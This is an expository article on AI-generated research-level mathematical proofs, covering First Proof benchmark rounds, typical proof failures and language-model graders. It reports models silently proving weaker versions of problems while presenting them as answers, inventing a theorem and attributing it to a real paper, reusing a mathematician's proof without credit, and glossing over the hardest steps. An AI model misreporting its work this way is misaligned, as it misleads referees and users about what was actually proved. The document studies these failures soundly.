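The standard example is Hairer's Problem 1. It concerns probability distributions over random fields, which are very rough random functions on a three-dimensional box whose opposite faces are joined. The simplest such distribution is the free field. The Φ⁴₃ measure, from quantum field theory, adds an interaction to it. Two distributions are equivalent if they give probability zero to exactly the same events. Hairer asked whether adding a fixed smooth function ψ to every field turns the Φ⁴₃ measure into a distribution equivalent to the original.

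Some answers contained an incorrect proof that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to its shift by ψ. The proof starts from the claim that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the free field. By a classical theorem, the free field is equivalent to its own shift by ψ. Shifting both measures preserves their equivalence, so the shifted Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the shifted free field, hence to the free field, and hence to the original Φ⁴₃ measure. Every inference is valid, but the starting claim is false. In three dimensions the two measures are mutually singular, which means that some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other. The claim is true in two dimensions, which may be why it sounds so plausible.

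The correct answer to Hairer's question is also mutual singularity. Hairer and Jacopo Peroni prove this by taking a random field at finer and finer resolution N and computing a cubic expression from it, with corrections that cancel the fastest-growing parts. They divide the result by (log N)^γ, where γ is between 1/2 and 1. For a field from the Φ⁴₃ measure, the quotient tends to 0. Adding ψ to the field gives the quotient an extra term at least as large as a constant times (log N)^(1−γ), which grows without limit. So the quotient tends to 0 with probability 1 before the shift and probability 0 after it.

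A proof can also rely on an unstated premise when it applies a real theorem outside its hypotheses. Problem 7, by Shmuel Weinberger, asks whether a certain kind of group can be the fundamental group of a closed manifold with a special property. One version of Aletheia solved the problem, while the other produced a proof that experts called critically flawed. It relied on the rule that if one space covers another two-to-one, its Euler characteristic is twice as large. The rule holds for a space made of finitely many cells, because the Euler characteristic is the number of even-dimensional cells minus the number of odd-dimensional ones, and each cell in the original space has two copies in the cover. The proof used the rule without the finiteness it requires. Weinberger's post-mortem describes an infinite space that covers another two-to-one although both have Euler characteristic 1.

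Weinberger could also reject a whole family of answers without checking their steps. These answers used only two properties of the manifold, and a paper by Fowler constructs spaces that have both properties and a fundamental group of the kind the answers claimed was impossible. Any argument from those two properties alone must therefore be wrong. Nikhil Srivastava made a similar point about Problem 4, an inequality for polynomials whose roots are all real. The inequality is false for polynomials in general, so ChatGPT's attempt, which never used the fact that the roots are real, could not have worked. A reader who knows a counterexample to a theorem without one of its hypotheses can quickly check a proof by looking for where it uses that hypothesis. This check doesn't locate the false line, and a proof can use every hypothesis and still be wrong.

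To find out how common these faults are, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those the organizers tested, write eight proofs for Problems 1, 2 and 5. All eight failed. The citation program extracted 22 references and confirmed 16, and none of the other six was definitely fabricated. Every proof, when read by hand, contained at least one smuggled premise, and the paper attributes all eight failures to this fault. One proof contained the false equivalence from Problem 1 almost word for word, introduced as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory".

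They also tried to automate the search. A program looked for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and a second model judged whether each sentence made a claim the proof depended on but did not support. All five sentences it flagged were real cases, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the others, the bad premise came without such a phrase. For instance, one attempt at Problem 2 applied a theorem about an integral that lacks the extra matrix in the question, although that matrix is what makes the question hard.

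The audit is good evidence that letting a model look up papers as it writes would not have prevented these eight failures, because none of them depended on a false citation. It can't establish how often premise smuggling occurs in general, because it covers only one weak model and three questions, and a single person did the reading. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also chose those questions because the post-mortems had already reported invented citations or smuggled premises there. Their suggestion that stronger models are more prone to fabricating citations has even weaker support. The post-mortems report outright inventions only for Problem 5, and several of the other failures they describe are false claims with no source.

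### Silent reformulation

A model can also solve an easier, related problem and present the result as an answer to the original. In Problem 3, Lauren Williams asked for a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random among finitely many states. Certain polynomials determined the share of time the chain had to spend in each state in the long run. The chain also had to be nontrivial, meaning that its jump probabilities are not described using those polynomials.

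The best answers used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which works for any target distribution. Suppose the target is to spend 2/3 of the time in state A and 1/3 in state B. The chain accepts every proposed jump from B to A, but accepts a jump from A to B only with probability (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. The flow from A to B is then 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and the flow back is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, so the shares stay constant. The algorithm takes the target shares as input, which Williams had ruled out. Some answers obscured this flaw by replacing the polynomials with an equivalent formula. Others switched to a different, similarly named family of polynomials, for which Ayyer, Martin and Williams had already published a solution.

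OpenAI's attempt at the same problem was instead an objection to the question. For some values of the variables, the prescribed shares in the smallest case are −1/17 and 18/17, which can't be fractions of time. The arithmetic is right, but a mathematician would naturally restrict the variables to values that give sensible shares and then look for the chain. The attempt mentioned this option but went no further, so it did not solve the problem, though it was clear which reading of the question it addressed.

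Problem 2 asks for one W that works for every π, but some attempts constructed a W that depended on π. The order in which W and π are chosen makes a large difference. For example, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. If W can depend on π, Nelson wrote, the problem is much easier and mathematicians already know the solution. Only some of these attempts included an acknowledgement that the result was weaker.

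An and colleagues saw the same behaviour while building QED. Models changed a quantifier (a "for every" or a "there exists"), strengthened an assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved a special case. Their harness now compares the statement in the proof with the original word by word, which a person can also do in minutes. This comparison would have caught the W that depended on π if the proof had accurately stated what it proved. Catching the Metropolis–Hastings answers requires a reader who understands why the question has a nontriviality clause, because an answer could copy the question exactly and still violate that clause.

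### Local-to-global gaps

Some proofs handle every small piece of an object correctly but never show that the pieces fit together. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call this omission a local-to-global gap. On a Möbius strip, for example, one can paint any small patch red on one side and blue on the other, but cannot continue the colouring consistently around the whole strip.

Their example is Problem 8, by Mohammed Abouzaid, about a surface made of flat faces in four-dimensional space, with four faces meeting at every corner. The faces are Lagrangian, a geometric condition that comes from mechanics, and the question is whether one can smooth the surface while keeping it Lagrangian. The two best answers in the organizers' tests correctly smoothed the surface near each corner, using essentially the same linear algebra as Abouzaid's own solution. The next step was to extend the smoothing along the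 edges.

One answer claimed that non-overlapping regions can be chosen around the edges and corners. But every edge ends at a corner, so a region that contains the whole edge must overlap the regions around its ends. The other answer smoothed the corners first, which changed the shape of the surface along the adjoining edges. Its procedure for smoothing edges assumed the original shape, so it no longer applied.

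Abouzaid knew there was a gap before he found the false sentence. The answers moved the neighborhood of each corner and edge into a standard position, using a separate change of coordinates each time, but did not discuss whether these changes were compatible. He then had to read carefully to find the mistake in one of the answers. He believes both answers can be repaired, but only with long calculations that his own proof mostly avoids.

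Experts disagreed about the same part of Aletheia's better solution to Problem 8. Of the seven mathematicians who read it, five accepted it and two considered it incomplete because it gave too little detail on extending the smoothing from the corners to the edges. Feng and colleagues concluded that the readers agreed about the mathematics but differed over what counts as "publishable after minor revisions". Specialists who understood the argument still disagreed about whether it had omitted a routine step or left a gap.

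### Error rates in other tests

A year before First Proof, models did badly on much easier problems. Van Doorn reported in *Proof or Bluff* (2025), a forum thread named after the study it discusses, that leading public models averaged less than 2 points out of 42 on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. He took this as support for the view that complicated mathematical reasoning requires a trusted checker such as Lean. By July 2025, an OpenAI model had scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI describes this model as a general-purpose reasoning model.

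The most systematic error counts for research-level proofs come from *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a private collection of 77 problems that the team has continued to update. The models can search the web and use mathematical software. Each problem's author grades the proofs without knowing which model wrote them, and marks the kinds of error they contain. GPT-5.4, the best model in the comparison, solved an estimated 49% of the problems completely, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 32%.

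Graders found logical errors, including unfounded assumptions and false implications, in 42% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers, or about 20 of 48. Every other kind of error, including invented results and calculation mistakes, appeared in less than 20% of each model's answers. The categories don't exactly match Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's, but the results are consistent with the impression from First Proof that false steps are a bigger problem than false references. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages describe early 2026.

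In the typical failure that Schmitt and colleagues also describe, most of the answer is sound, but a single extra assumption or incorrect claim makes the problem much easier. The answer presents this step confidently, often as a consequence of a "well-known result". Different models sometimes take the same shortcut, so similar proofs from three models are weaker confirmation than they seem. The models also almost never decline to answer, even when the question is an open problem. First Proof had a few exceptions. Aletheia's developers designed it to return nothing when it fails, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote that it could not answer Problem 6 and proved a smaller fact instead.

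An and colleagues noticed that models tended to write out routine steps at length and then pass over the central difficulty with "clearly" or "it is straightforward to verify". Their harness therefore requires the model to mark the key original steps, and its checkers look at whether those steps have real proofs. A human reader can likewise start by working out which step should be hardest and seeing how much space the proof gives it.

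Even experts who know a problem well sometimes grade the same answer differently. When Schmitt and colleagues had several people mark the same answers on a scale from 0 to 3, the scores were identical in 56% of cases and within one point in 90%.

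## First Proof's later rounds: paid referees grade the machines

Some solutions from the first round of First Proof were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. In some cases, nobody could tell how much mathematicians had guided the models. The organizers therefore ran the second round, in June 2026, as a formal benchmark with paid referees. Nature described it as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems missing from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

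### Running the systems and refereeing blind

For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians again contributed solved problems that they had not made public, but the proofs could now run to eight pages. Each problem was first tried on several models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.5, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems that the organizers chose.

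Entrants could use only models available to the public, which excluded Google's Aletheia. Four systems took part. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a stronger version than the one in the preliminary tests, given a single prompt for each problem. The other three were university harnesses: ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University), the UCLA Moonshot Harness, and Momus (Princeton). ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Momus on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The organizers ran all four on their own cloud account, gave each 24 hours, and allowed no human input after the start.

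This produced 39 solutions. The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and sent each solution to two or three of 30 specialists, who met at Harvard for two days. The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. They considered an error minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to correct it without showing them the result. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. The editors settled on one verdict for each solution and counted the top two categories as passes.

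| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil received only nine verdicts because errors on OpenAI's servers left it without an answer to Problem 6. Momus also had technical trouble, so its score may understate what it can do.

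Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. On two others, the best attempt needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, a question in metric geometry. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, thought the unsolved problems were further from the published literature but not necessarily harder, according to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of Nature's report.

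### Easy steps in full, hard steps in a phrase

The referees repeatedly found solutions that wrote out the routine steps and rushed through the hardest one, a pattern An and colleagues had noticed while building their harness. The UCLA solution to Problem 9, which passed, spelled out that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 was readable and spent a long time on easy material, but it covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph. That paragraph relied on standard arguments that were not sufficient and cited important works in the field that were unrelated to the claim.

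Problem 5 received both the most impressive solution of the round and a failure that was much harder to see. It concerns a curve that random noise constantly disturbs and that receives a sudden push wherever its height is zero. A probability distribution over such curves is an equilibrium if the motion leaves it unchanged, and the question was whether there can be more than one. The three mathematicians who set the problem took four to five weeks to prove that there can't. ProofCouncil proved this in a different way and obtained a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

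ChatGPT also claimed a complete proof. It correctly showed that a certain equilibrium exists. To rule out a second one, it needed to show that no starting curve leads to events that have probability zero under the first. ChatGPT called this the "key point" and cited a theorem for it, but the theorem covers only *almost every* starting curve, so it can fail on a set of curves with probability zero under the first equilibrium. A second equilibrium could consist entirely of curves from that set, so the theorem doesn't rule one out. The organizers thought that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

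### A rejected answer to Problem 3

Problem 3, by Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, is easier to state. Suppose someone divides a prize into shares, possibly unequal, and a player wins each share independently with probability p. On average the player wins a fraction p of the prize. For which p is the chance of winning at least that fraction at least p, however the prize is divided?

Small cases rule out most large values of p. With two equal shares and p = 0.6, the player must win both to reach the average, which has probability 0.36. The same example works for every p between 1/2 and 1, because p² is less than p. With three equal shares and p = 0.4, the player must win at least two, which has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. This example works for every p between 1/3 and 1/2. The inequality holds at 1/2 and at 1, so the difficult values are those from 0 to 1/3.

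Milojević and Sudakov noticed a connection with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old. Suppose the player instead receives exactly k of n shares, chosen at random, and so wins a fraction k/n on average. The conjecture implies that if n is at least 4k, the player wins at least this average with probability at least k/n. This is the same inequality with the shares handed out differently. The conjecture is only partly proved, and Milojević and Sudakov used the proved part to derive their inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that proving the inequality for p up to 1/3 may be about as hard as proving the conjecture.

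ChatGPT's submission claimed to cover the whole range and relied on two lemmas. The first compares an arbitrary division of the prize with a division into equal shares, where the number of shares won follows a binomial distribution. The second bounds the probability that a binomial variable reaches its mean. Given both lemmas, the rest of the argument is short, and the referees thought it was correct.

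Neither lemma appears in the works the submission cited for it, and the submission did not explain how to derive them. The referees pointed out that even a slightly weaker form of the first lemma, with "greater than" replaced by "at least", would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is open. The proof from the UCLA harness, which used the same base model, depended on a similar pair of lemmas, and its referees constructed an explicit counterexample to the comparison. Every referee who read either submission recommended rejection.

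Someone who knew about the connection with the older conjecture could have become suspicious before opening any of the cited works, because the submissions derived such a strong result from so little. But hardly anyone knew about the connection, and models do now solve famous open problems, so a surprisingly strong conclusion is not enough to dismiss a proof, although it is a useful warning sign.

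ProofCouncil's claims were narrower. It gave the counterexamples for large p and proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive integer, and for p = 2/k with k ≥ 6. The result for 2/k appears to be new. ProofCouncil also missed the link to the conjecture, although its main tool was a special case of the conjecture in a different form. The referees recommended minor revisions.

ChatGPT made a more blatant version of the same mistake on Problem 4. Larry Guth, who set the problem, asked for a proof that certain maps between four-dimensional boxes can exist only if the boxes' side lengths satisfy one of two inequalities. ChatGPT's solution presented a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially equivalent to the statement it had to prove, attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of one of Guth's papers, and deduced the answer in a few easy steps. The paper contains no such statement. All three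 referees caught the false citation, which anyone could have found by checking the paper.

A reader could detect another failure on the same problem without consulting a source. Momus's solution began with two inequalities between quantities that depend on the sizes of the boxes. If all the lengths double, the left sides grow by a factor of 16 and the right sides by a factor of 32, so neither inequality can hold at every size. Physicists use the same check when they compare the units on both sides of an equation. The check takes a minute, but many false inequalities pass it.

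### A correct proof with someone else's labels

Problem 2 concerned Möbius bands, made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. Richard Schwartz had proved in a 2025 paper that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. His question for First Proof replaced the bending of paper with maps that stretch and squeeze triangles, so that a model would have to find its own proof, or recognize that his was relevant and adapt it, rather than just quote his theorem. Schwartz estimated that a good graduate student who knew his solution could do this fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years.

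ProofCouncil, UCLA and ChatGPT all produced correct translations. ProofCouncil followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places, using his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite him. UCLA's solution used the same labels and cited two older authors on Möbius bands, but not Schwartz. ChatGPT's solution cited him only as background for the second half, although the first half was the part that followed his argument. All three received minor revisions because of the rule that protected correct proofs. The organizers wrote that a human who submitted such work would have been accused of plagiarism.

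The omission is unfair to Schwartz and misleads readers about what the systems did. Without the citation, the systems seem to have found in a day an argument that took Schwartz about four years of intermittent work. In the second half, ProofCouncil did contribute its own six-triangle construction, which surprised the referees.

Momus made the opposite mistake by citing Schwartz's theorem as though it applied directly. The theorem is about maps that preserve distances within the strip, and the maps in the problem don't. Searching for the source of a proof's main idea would expose the missing credit in the first three solutions, but finding Momus's error requires comparing the theorem's hypotheses with the problem's.

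### Marks below zero

The second round had no penalty for wrong answers. On Problem 4, ProofCouncil made some progress beyond the literature and stated clearly that it had not proved the result. It received the same verdict as ChatGPT, which had invented a theorem, and both answers counted the same as a blank page in the total of passes.

In the third round, held in October 2026, five systems attempted ten new problems whose known proofs were at most 12 pages long. Thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymized answers. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, and declining a problem scored 0, which gave systems a new incentive to decline rather than submit an incorrect proof.

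Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and a system has probability p of being right. Its expected score from submitting is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is greater than 1/2. At p = 0.4, it loses 0.2 points on average by submitting and should leave the problem blank. In the actual round, referees could also give scores in between, so the break-even point was not exactly 1/2. To benefit from the rule, a system needs a realistic estimate of its chance of being right.

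*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the correctness results. An answer counted as correct if the referees' average was at least 0.5. The last column below is a simplified score that adds 1 for each correct answer and subtracts 1 for every other submission.

| System | Main base model | Submitted | Correct | Simplified score |
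| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | (run directly) | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Siege, a workflow from Anthropic, was the only system that declined any problems. It solved one fewer than MerLean, but 60% of the proofs it submitted were correct, compared with 40% of MerLean's, which is why the simplified score puts Siege ahead. Headlines report the number of correct answers, which still rewards developers for submitting everything.

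Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Its submissions cost about $2,000 in total, and all of them contained major errors.

Separate scores also show when good mathematics is badly written. First Proof (2026) reported that about a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition. Only one of its ten answers was incorrect, so at least two of the badly written ones were correct. Referees judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions but only four of GPT-6 Astra's. The organizers considered this substantially better than before.

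Poor exposition makes checking slower and less certain. In the second round, one referee accepted every step of UCLA's proof for Problem 6 but found it hard to check line by line, because it interleaved technical arguments without explaining their purpose. UCLA's solution to Problem 7 used the word "admissible" throughout but never defined it. The referees guessed that it meant a condition from the question, and under that reading the proof was correct. Prompting a model to write more clearly may help only a little. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tested models with different style instructions and found that these could change each measure of a proof's quality, sometimes with drawbacks, but that each model largely kept its own way of writing.

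### What ten problems can measure

ProofCouncil led GPT-6 Astra in the third round because it solved three problems that Astra did not, while Astra solved one that ProofCouncil did not. If a coin toss had decided each of these four problems, a split of 3–1 or more in either direction would have occurred with probability 10/16. The scores alone therefore don't establish that the harness improves on its base model, although its design makes this plausible.

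ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run in the third round, and GPT-6 Astra cost $36. In the second round, the UCLA harness cost about 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone and passed the same number of problems. Mohammed Abouzaid, another organizer, said in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that systems had in some cases run up almost $1,000 in charges to get a wrong answer. He worries that mathematicians will need large grants to pay technology companies for this kind of work.

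Grading also takes a lot of human attention. Williams called grading machine solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task". When ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 cited the literature for a fact that does not appear in it, the referees spent a lot of time trying to prove the fact themselves. They believed it was probably true but could not see a quick way to fill the gap.

The referees rarely disagreed about whether a solution should pass. Jiang and colleagues list the individual recommendations for the second round, and the referees split on whether to pass only one of the 39 solutions, UCLA's proof with the undefined word. Two recommended minor revisions and one recommended major revisions. The editors rejected ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8, although two of its three referees favoured major revisions. The referees agreed much more than the experts who assessed Aletheia's solution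 to the earlier round's Problem 8, where two of seven dissented. But the referees were in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions, so their verdicts were not fully independent.

The scores from different rounds can't simply be added together or read as a trend, because the rounds used different problems, different limits on the length of the known proofs and different grading scales. First Proof reported that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. The referees had passed six of ProofCouncil's solutions, so its gain is two only if its blank on Problem 6 also counts as solved. The organizers thought it would probably have solved that problem, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did. Several models had already failed to solve the June problems, so a score of five out of ten there does not mean that the model could solve half of all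 research problems with proofs of that length.

Results from teams that tried the problems on their own are even less comparable. Jiang and colleagues ran their harness, Ansatz, on the third round's problems and reported solutions to nine, the same nine as ProofCouncil. The harness used a language model to select which proofs to accept, and no expert has graded them.

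## Language models as proof checkers, tested against human referees

First Proof paid specialists to referee proofs, but few teams that generate proofs can afford to, so most use a grader, which is a language model instructed to judge whether a proof is correct. Harnesses use graders to choose which drafts to revise and which to submit. A grader can miss an error or raise a false alarm by objecting to a correct step. Measuring either fault requires proofs in which people have already found the errors, such as those covered by the referees' reports from First Proof's second round.

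Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built a test from these reports. One of them, Mohammed Abouzaid, also helped to organize First Proof. The team left out one of the four systems because each of its proofs contained so many errors. From the other three, they kept only solutions that the referees agreed either needed major revisions or were essentially flawless. That left 16 proofs, 13 with errors and 3 without. GPT-5.5 combined the reports into a list of 24 distinct errors, each with a quotation from the proof and a description of the fault. A grader gets credit only for identifying the same fault, not for just flagging the right passage.

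### Breaking a proof into claims

The simplest way to use a grader is to give it the whole proof and ask for a list of errors. Barkallah and colleagues compared this with pseudo-formalization, which gives a proof the structure of a Lean file but keeps it in ordinary language. A Lean file consists of separate lemmas with explicit hypotheses, so a person can check one lemma using only the statements of the others.

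First, a model rewrites the proof as a series of modules. Each module has a list of premises, a conclusion, an argument meant to derive the conclusion from the premises, and a list of the other modules whose conclusions the argument uses. These links must not form a loop, because if lemma A depends on lemma B and B depends on A, the proof has established neither. A small lemma can inherit the premises of the larger result that contains it, so the rewrite doesn't have to repeat "let S be a vector space" each time.

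The rewriter must not improve the proof. If it filled a gap, nobody could find the gap in the new version. For the First Proof solutions, it was instructed to add nothing. Where the original asserts a step without justification, the rewriter had to do the same or write "None" as the argument. Further model calls compare the modules with the original and trigger a new version if a claim has become stronger or weaker.

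In the next step, block verification, a model checks each module in a separate call. The model sees the module's premises, conclusion and argument, plus the statements of any other modules the argument uses, which it assumes are true. It decides whether the argument establishes the conclusion and whether each earlier result applies. In a last call, the calibrator compares the objections with the original proof and discards any that arose only from the rewriting.

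Barkallah and colleagues give an example from a model's solution to the sixth problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An earlier part of the solution shows that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. A reader of the whole solution may have forgotten the exact wording by the time the lemma appears. The module for the lemma puts the earlier statement next to the argument that misuses it, and the model checking the module detected the difference.

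Models also tend to do worse on longer inputs, and short modules keep the input to each call about the same size however long the proof is. But cutting up a proof does not help by itself. On Hard2Verify, a collection of 200 model-written solutions to competition problems, Barkallah and colleagues had a model judge each original step without the rest of the solution, and it did far worse than with plain prompting. Results also fell below plain prompting when they kept the modules but stopped the calibrator from rejecting objections, so rewriting a proof evidently creates some false alarms.

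### The referees' 24 errors

For the First Proof solutions, the team used GPT-5.5 with web search. Both methods began by checking whether the solution proved the statement in the question. For both, the team also instructed the model to look up each cited theorem, compare its hypotheses one at a time with the situation in the proof, and look for counterexamples. The table shows the results of a single run. Barkallah and colleagues report the percentages, and the approximate counts are calculated from them.

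| Method | Errors found, of 24 | False alarms | Share of errors found | Share of objections that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pseudo-formalization | about 16 | about 5 | 66% | 77% |
| Plain prompting | about 13 | about 4 | 54% | 76% |

Pseudo-formalization found about three more errors than plain prompting and raised about one more false alarm. This difference could easily be luck in such a small test, but the method also did better on larger ones. On Hard2Verify, with a smaller model and eight runs, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per solution. The team also collected 100 arXiv papers containing 109 errors that their authors later acknowledged. Pseudo-formalization found more of these errors than plain prompting, although both methods still missed roughly 40% after eight runs. It also cost about ten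 times as much, at $772 for the 100 papers compared with $76.

The error counts for First Proof are uncertain because GPT-5.5 decided whether each objection matched an error the referees had found. The team checked eight of the matches credited to pseudo-formalization and rejected two. If a quarter of all its matches were wrong, the method would have found about 12 errors instead of 16. The team reports no such check for plain prompting, so pseudo-formalization's lead over it could be larger or smaller than three. The false-alarm counts are also uncertain, because they include every objection missing from the referees' list. Some of these objections may be right, since a referee who has found a fatal error has little reason to look for others.

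The instructions for both methods also contained a sample objection, in which a cited theorem holds for almost every x but the proof needs it for every x. The referees had found this fault in ChatGPT's answer to Problem 5. Since the test includes a flawed answer to that problem, the instructions may have revealed one of the 24 errors.

The test includes only three correct proofs, too few to estimate how often a grader would reject a correct one. It also leaves out every solution whose referees disagreed or asked only for minor revisions, and these are probably the hardest to judge.

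### How many proofs are left to read

People often use a grader to decide which proofs a human should read. Suppose that 30 of 100 proofs are correct, and that a grader accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 20% of the wrong ones. It accepts 27 correct proofs and 14 wrong ones, so only about 66% of the proofs it accepts are correct, even though it is right about most proofs of either kind. If only 3 of the 100 were correct, it would accept an average of 2.7 correct proofs and 19.4 wrong ones, and about 12% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

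Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, express this as the number of proofs that experts must read for each correct one they find. Let p be the proportion of proofs that are correct, a the proportion of correct proofs that the grader rejects, and b the proportion of wrong proofs that it accepts. The number is

1 + (1 − p)b / (p(1 − a)).

In the first example, p = 0.3, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, so experts would read about 1.5 proofs for each correct one, compared with 3.3 without a grader.

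Accepting a wrong proof wastes an expert's time, but rejecting a correct one may lose a discovery. Nie and colleagues therefore cap *a* at a level such as 5% and then try to make *b* as small as possible. They call this one-sided verification.

Their method, OSVerify, separates finding errors from judging them. One model looks for anything that might be wrong in the whole solution, then in each half and each quarter, with the full text available every time. A second model, the validator, judges each proposed error separately, 16 times, and each time labels it not real, minor or substantial. OSVerify rejects the solution if the validator labels any one error substantial often enough. With a higher threshold, OSVerify rejects fewer correct solutions but accepts more wrong ones.

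In October 2026 the team reported tests on 94 solutions to the 20 problems from First Proof's first two rounds. People had judged 35 valid and 59 invalid. The team used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model, as the grader, to imitate grading problems too hard for the grader to solve. They compared OSVerify with voting, in which the same model judged each whole solution 16 times. With at most 5% of valid solutions rejected, voting rejected 36% of the invalid ones and OSVerify rejected 58%. Training the validator on other problems raised OSVerify's rate to 62%. Experts would still have had to read about 38 invalid solutions after voting, 25 after OSVerify, and 22 after OSVerify with the trained validator.

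Nie and colleagues chose the number of votes required for rejection after seeing which test solutions were valid, which nobody would know in practice. They also tried a more realistic procedure on solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, setting the threshold with 100 valid solutions to other problems. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, so its advantage on Putnam problems did not depend on knowing which test solutions were valid. Nie and colleagues report no similar check for research problems.

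A single valid solution can change these results a great deal. When the team combined pseudo-formalization with voting on Hard2Verify, it could not reject any invalid solutions without also rejecting a valid one. When allowed to reject up to 5% of the valid solutions, it rejected 90% of the invalid ones. Hard2Verify has only 37 valid solutions by the team's count, so the 5% limit allows one false rejection, and the whole difference apparently came from one valid solution that the grader always rejected. With OSVerify's validator added, the combination rejected 93% of the invalid solutions and none of the valid ones.

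### When a gap is substantial

Nie and colleagues had the validator use different rules for different collections to decide whether a gap is substantial. Hard2Verify solutions have to meet the standards of a rigorous olympiad solution, so a gap is substantial if the solution omits a nontrivial argument that the result needs, even if the final answer is right. The rule for First Proof accepts expert-level sketches. A gap is minor if the solution states the claim it needs and outlines a coherent way to prove it, unless the validator can establish that the approach fails. The gap is minor even when the missing lemma is nontrivial and a reader could not readily supply it.

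A solution might state a difficult lemma, describe a sensible approach to proving it in two sentences, and move on. A grader should reject this solution under the olympiad rule, which counts the gap as substantial, but accept it under the First Proof rule, which counts the gap as minor. Barkallah and colleagues also tested graders on First Proof solutions, but told them to count a gap as an error if closing it would take a nontrivial result. Graders in the two studies could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same text, so the studies' accuracy figures can't be compared directly. Neither study had the same proofs graded under both rules, so the size of the effect is unknown.

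Human experts have the same difficulty, as shown by their disagreement over Aletheia's answer to Problem 8 in the first round. The lenient rule suits mathematicians who write for specialists, but it is risky for machine proofs, which often cover the hardest step with only a phrase. A grader that must refute that phrase to reject the proof will accept many proofs with such gaps. The strict rule would catch more of these gaps but would also reject some correct papers.

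Referees can also be wrong. Of the 42 Hard2Verify solutions that experts had marked as valid, Nie and colleagues reclassified five as invalid, and another expert confirmed the changes. One of the five concerns a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution includes the false claim that every cut must then run all the way across the large rectangle. A counterexample is a square divided into one rectangle that fills the top half and two smaller squares below. The cut between the small squares stops at the center of the large square, where only those two squares have a corner.

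### Marks out of seven

Olympiad judges give each solution a score from 0 to 7 rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested models on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They planted errors in correct solutions so that each should lose a particular number of points under the marking scheme. Two people marked each resulting solution.

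The main measure of agreement is 1 when two markers always give the same score and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. A three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. Agreement between the two human markers was 0.76. They gave identical marks to 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%. No model using the standard methods reached 0.70, even when given a correct solution and the marking scheme. Without these aids, the best result was 0.53. The test without aids is closer to research, where a new theorem comes with no marking scheme.

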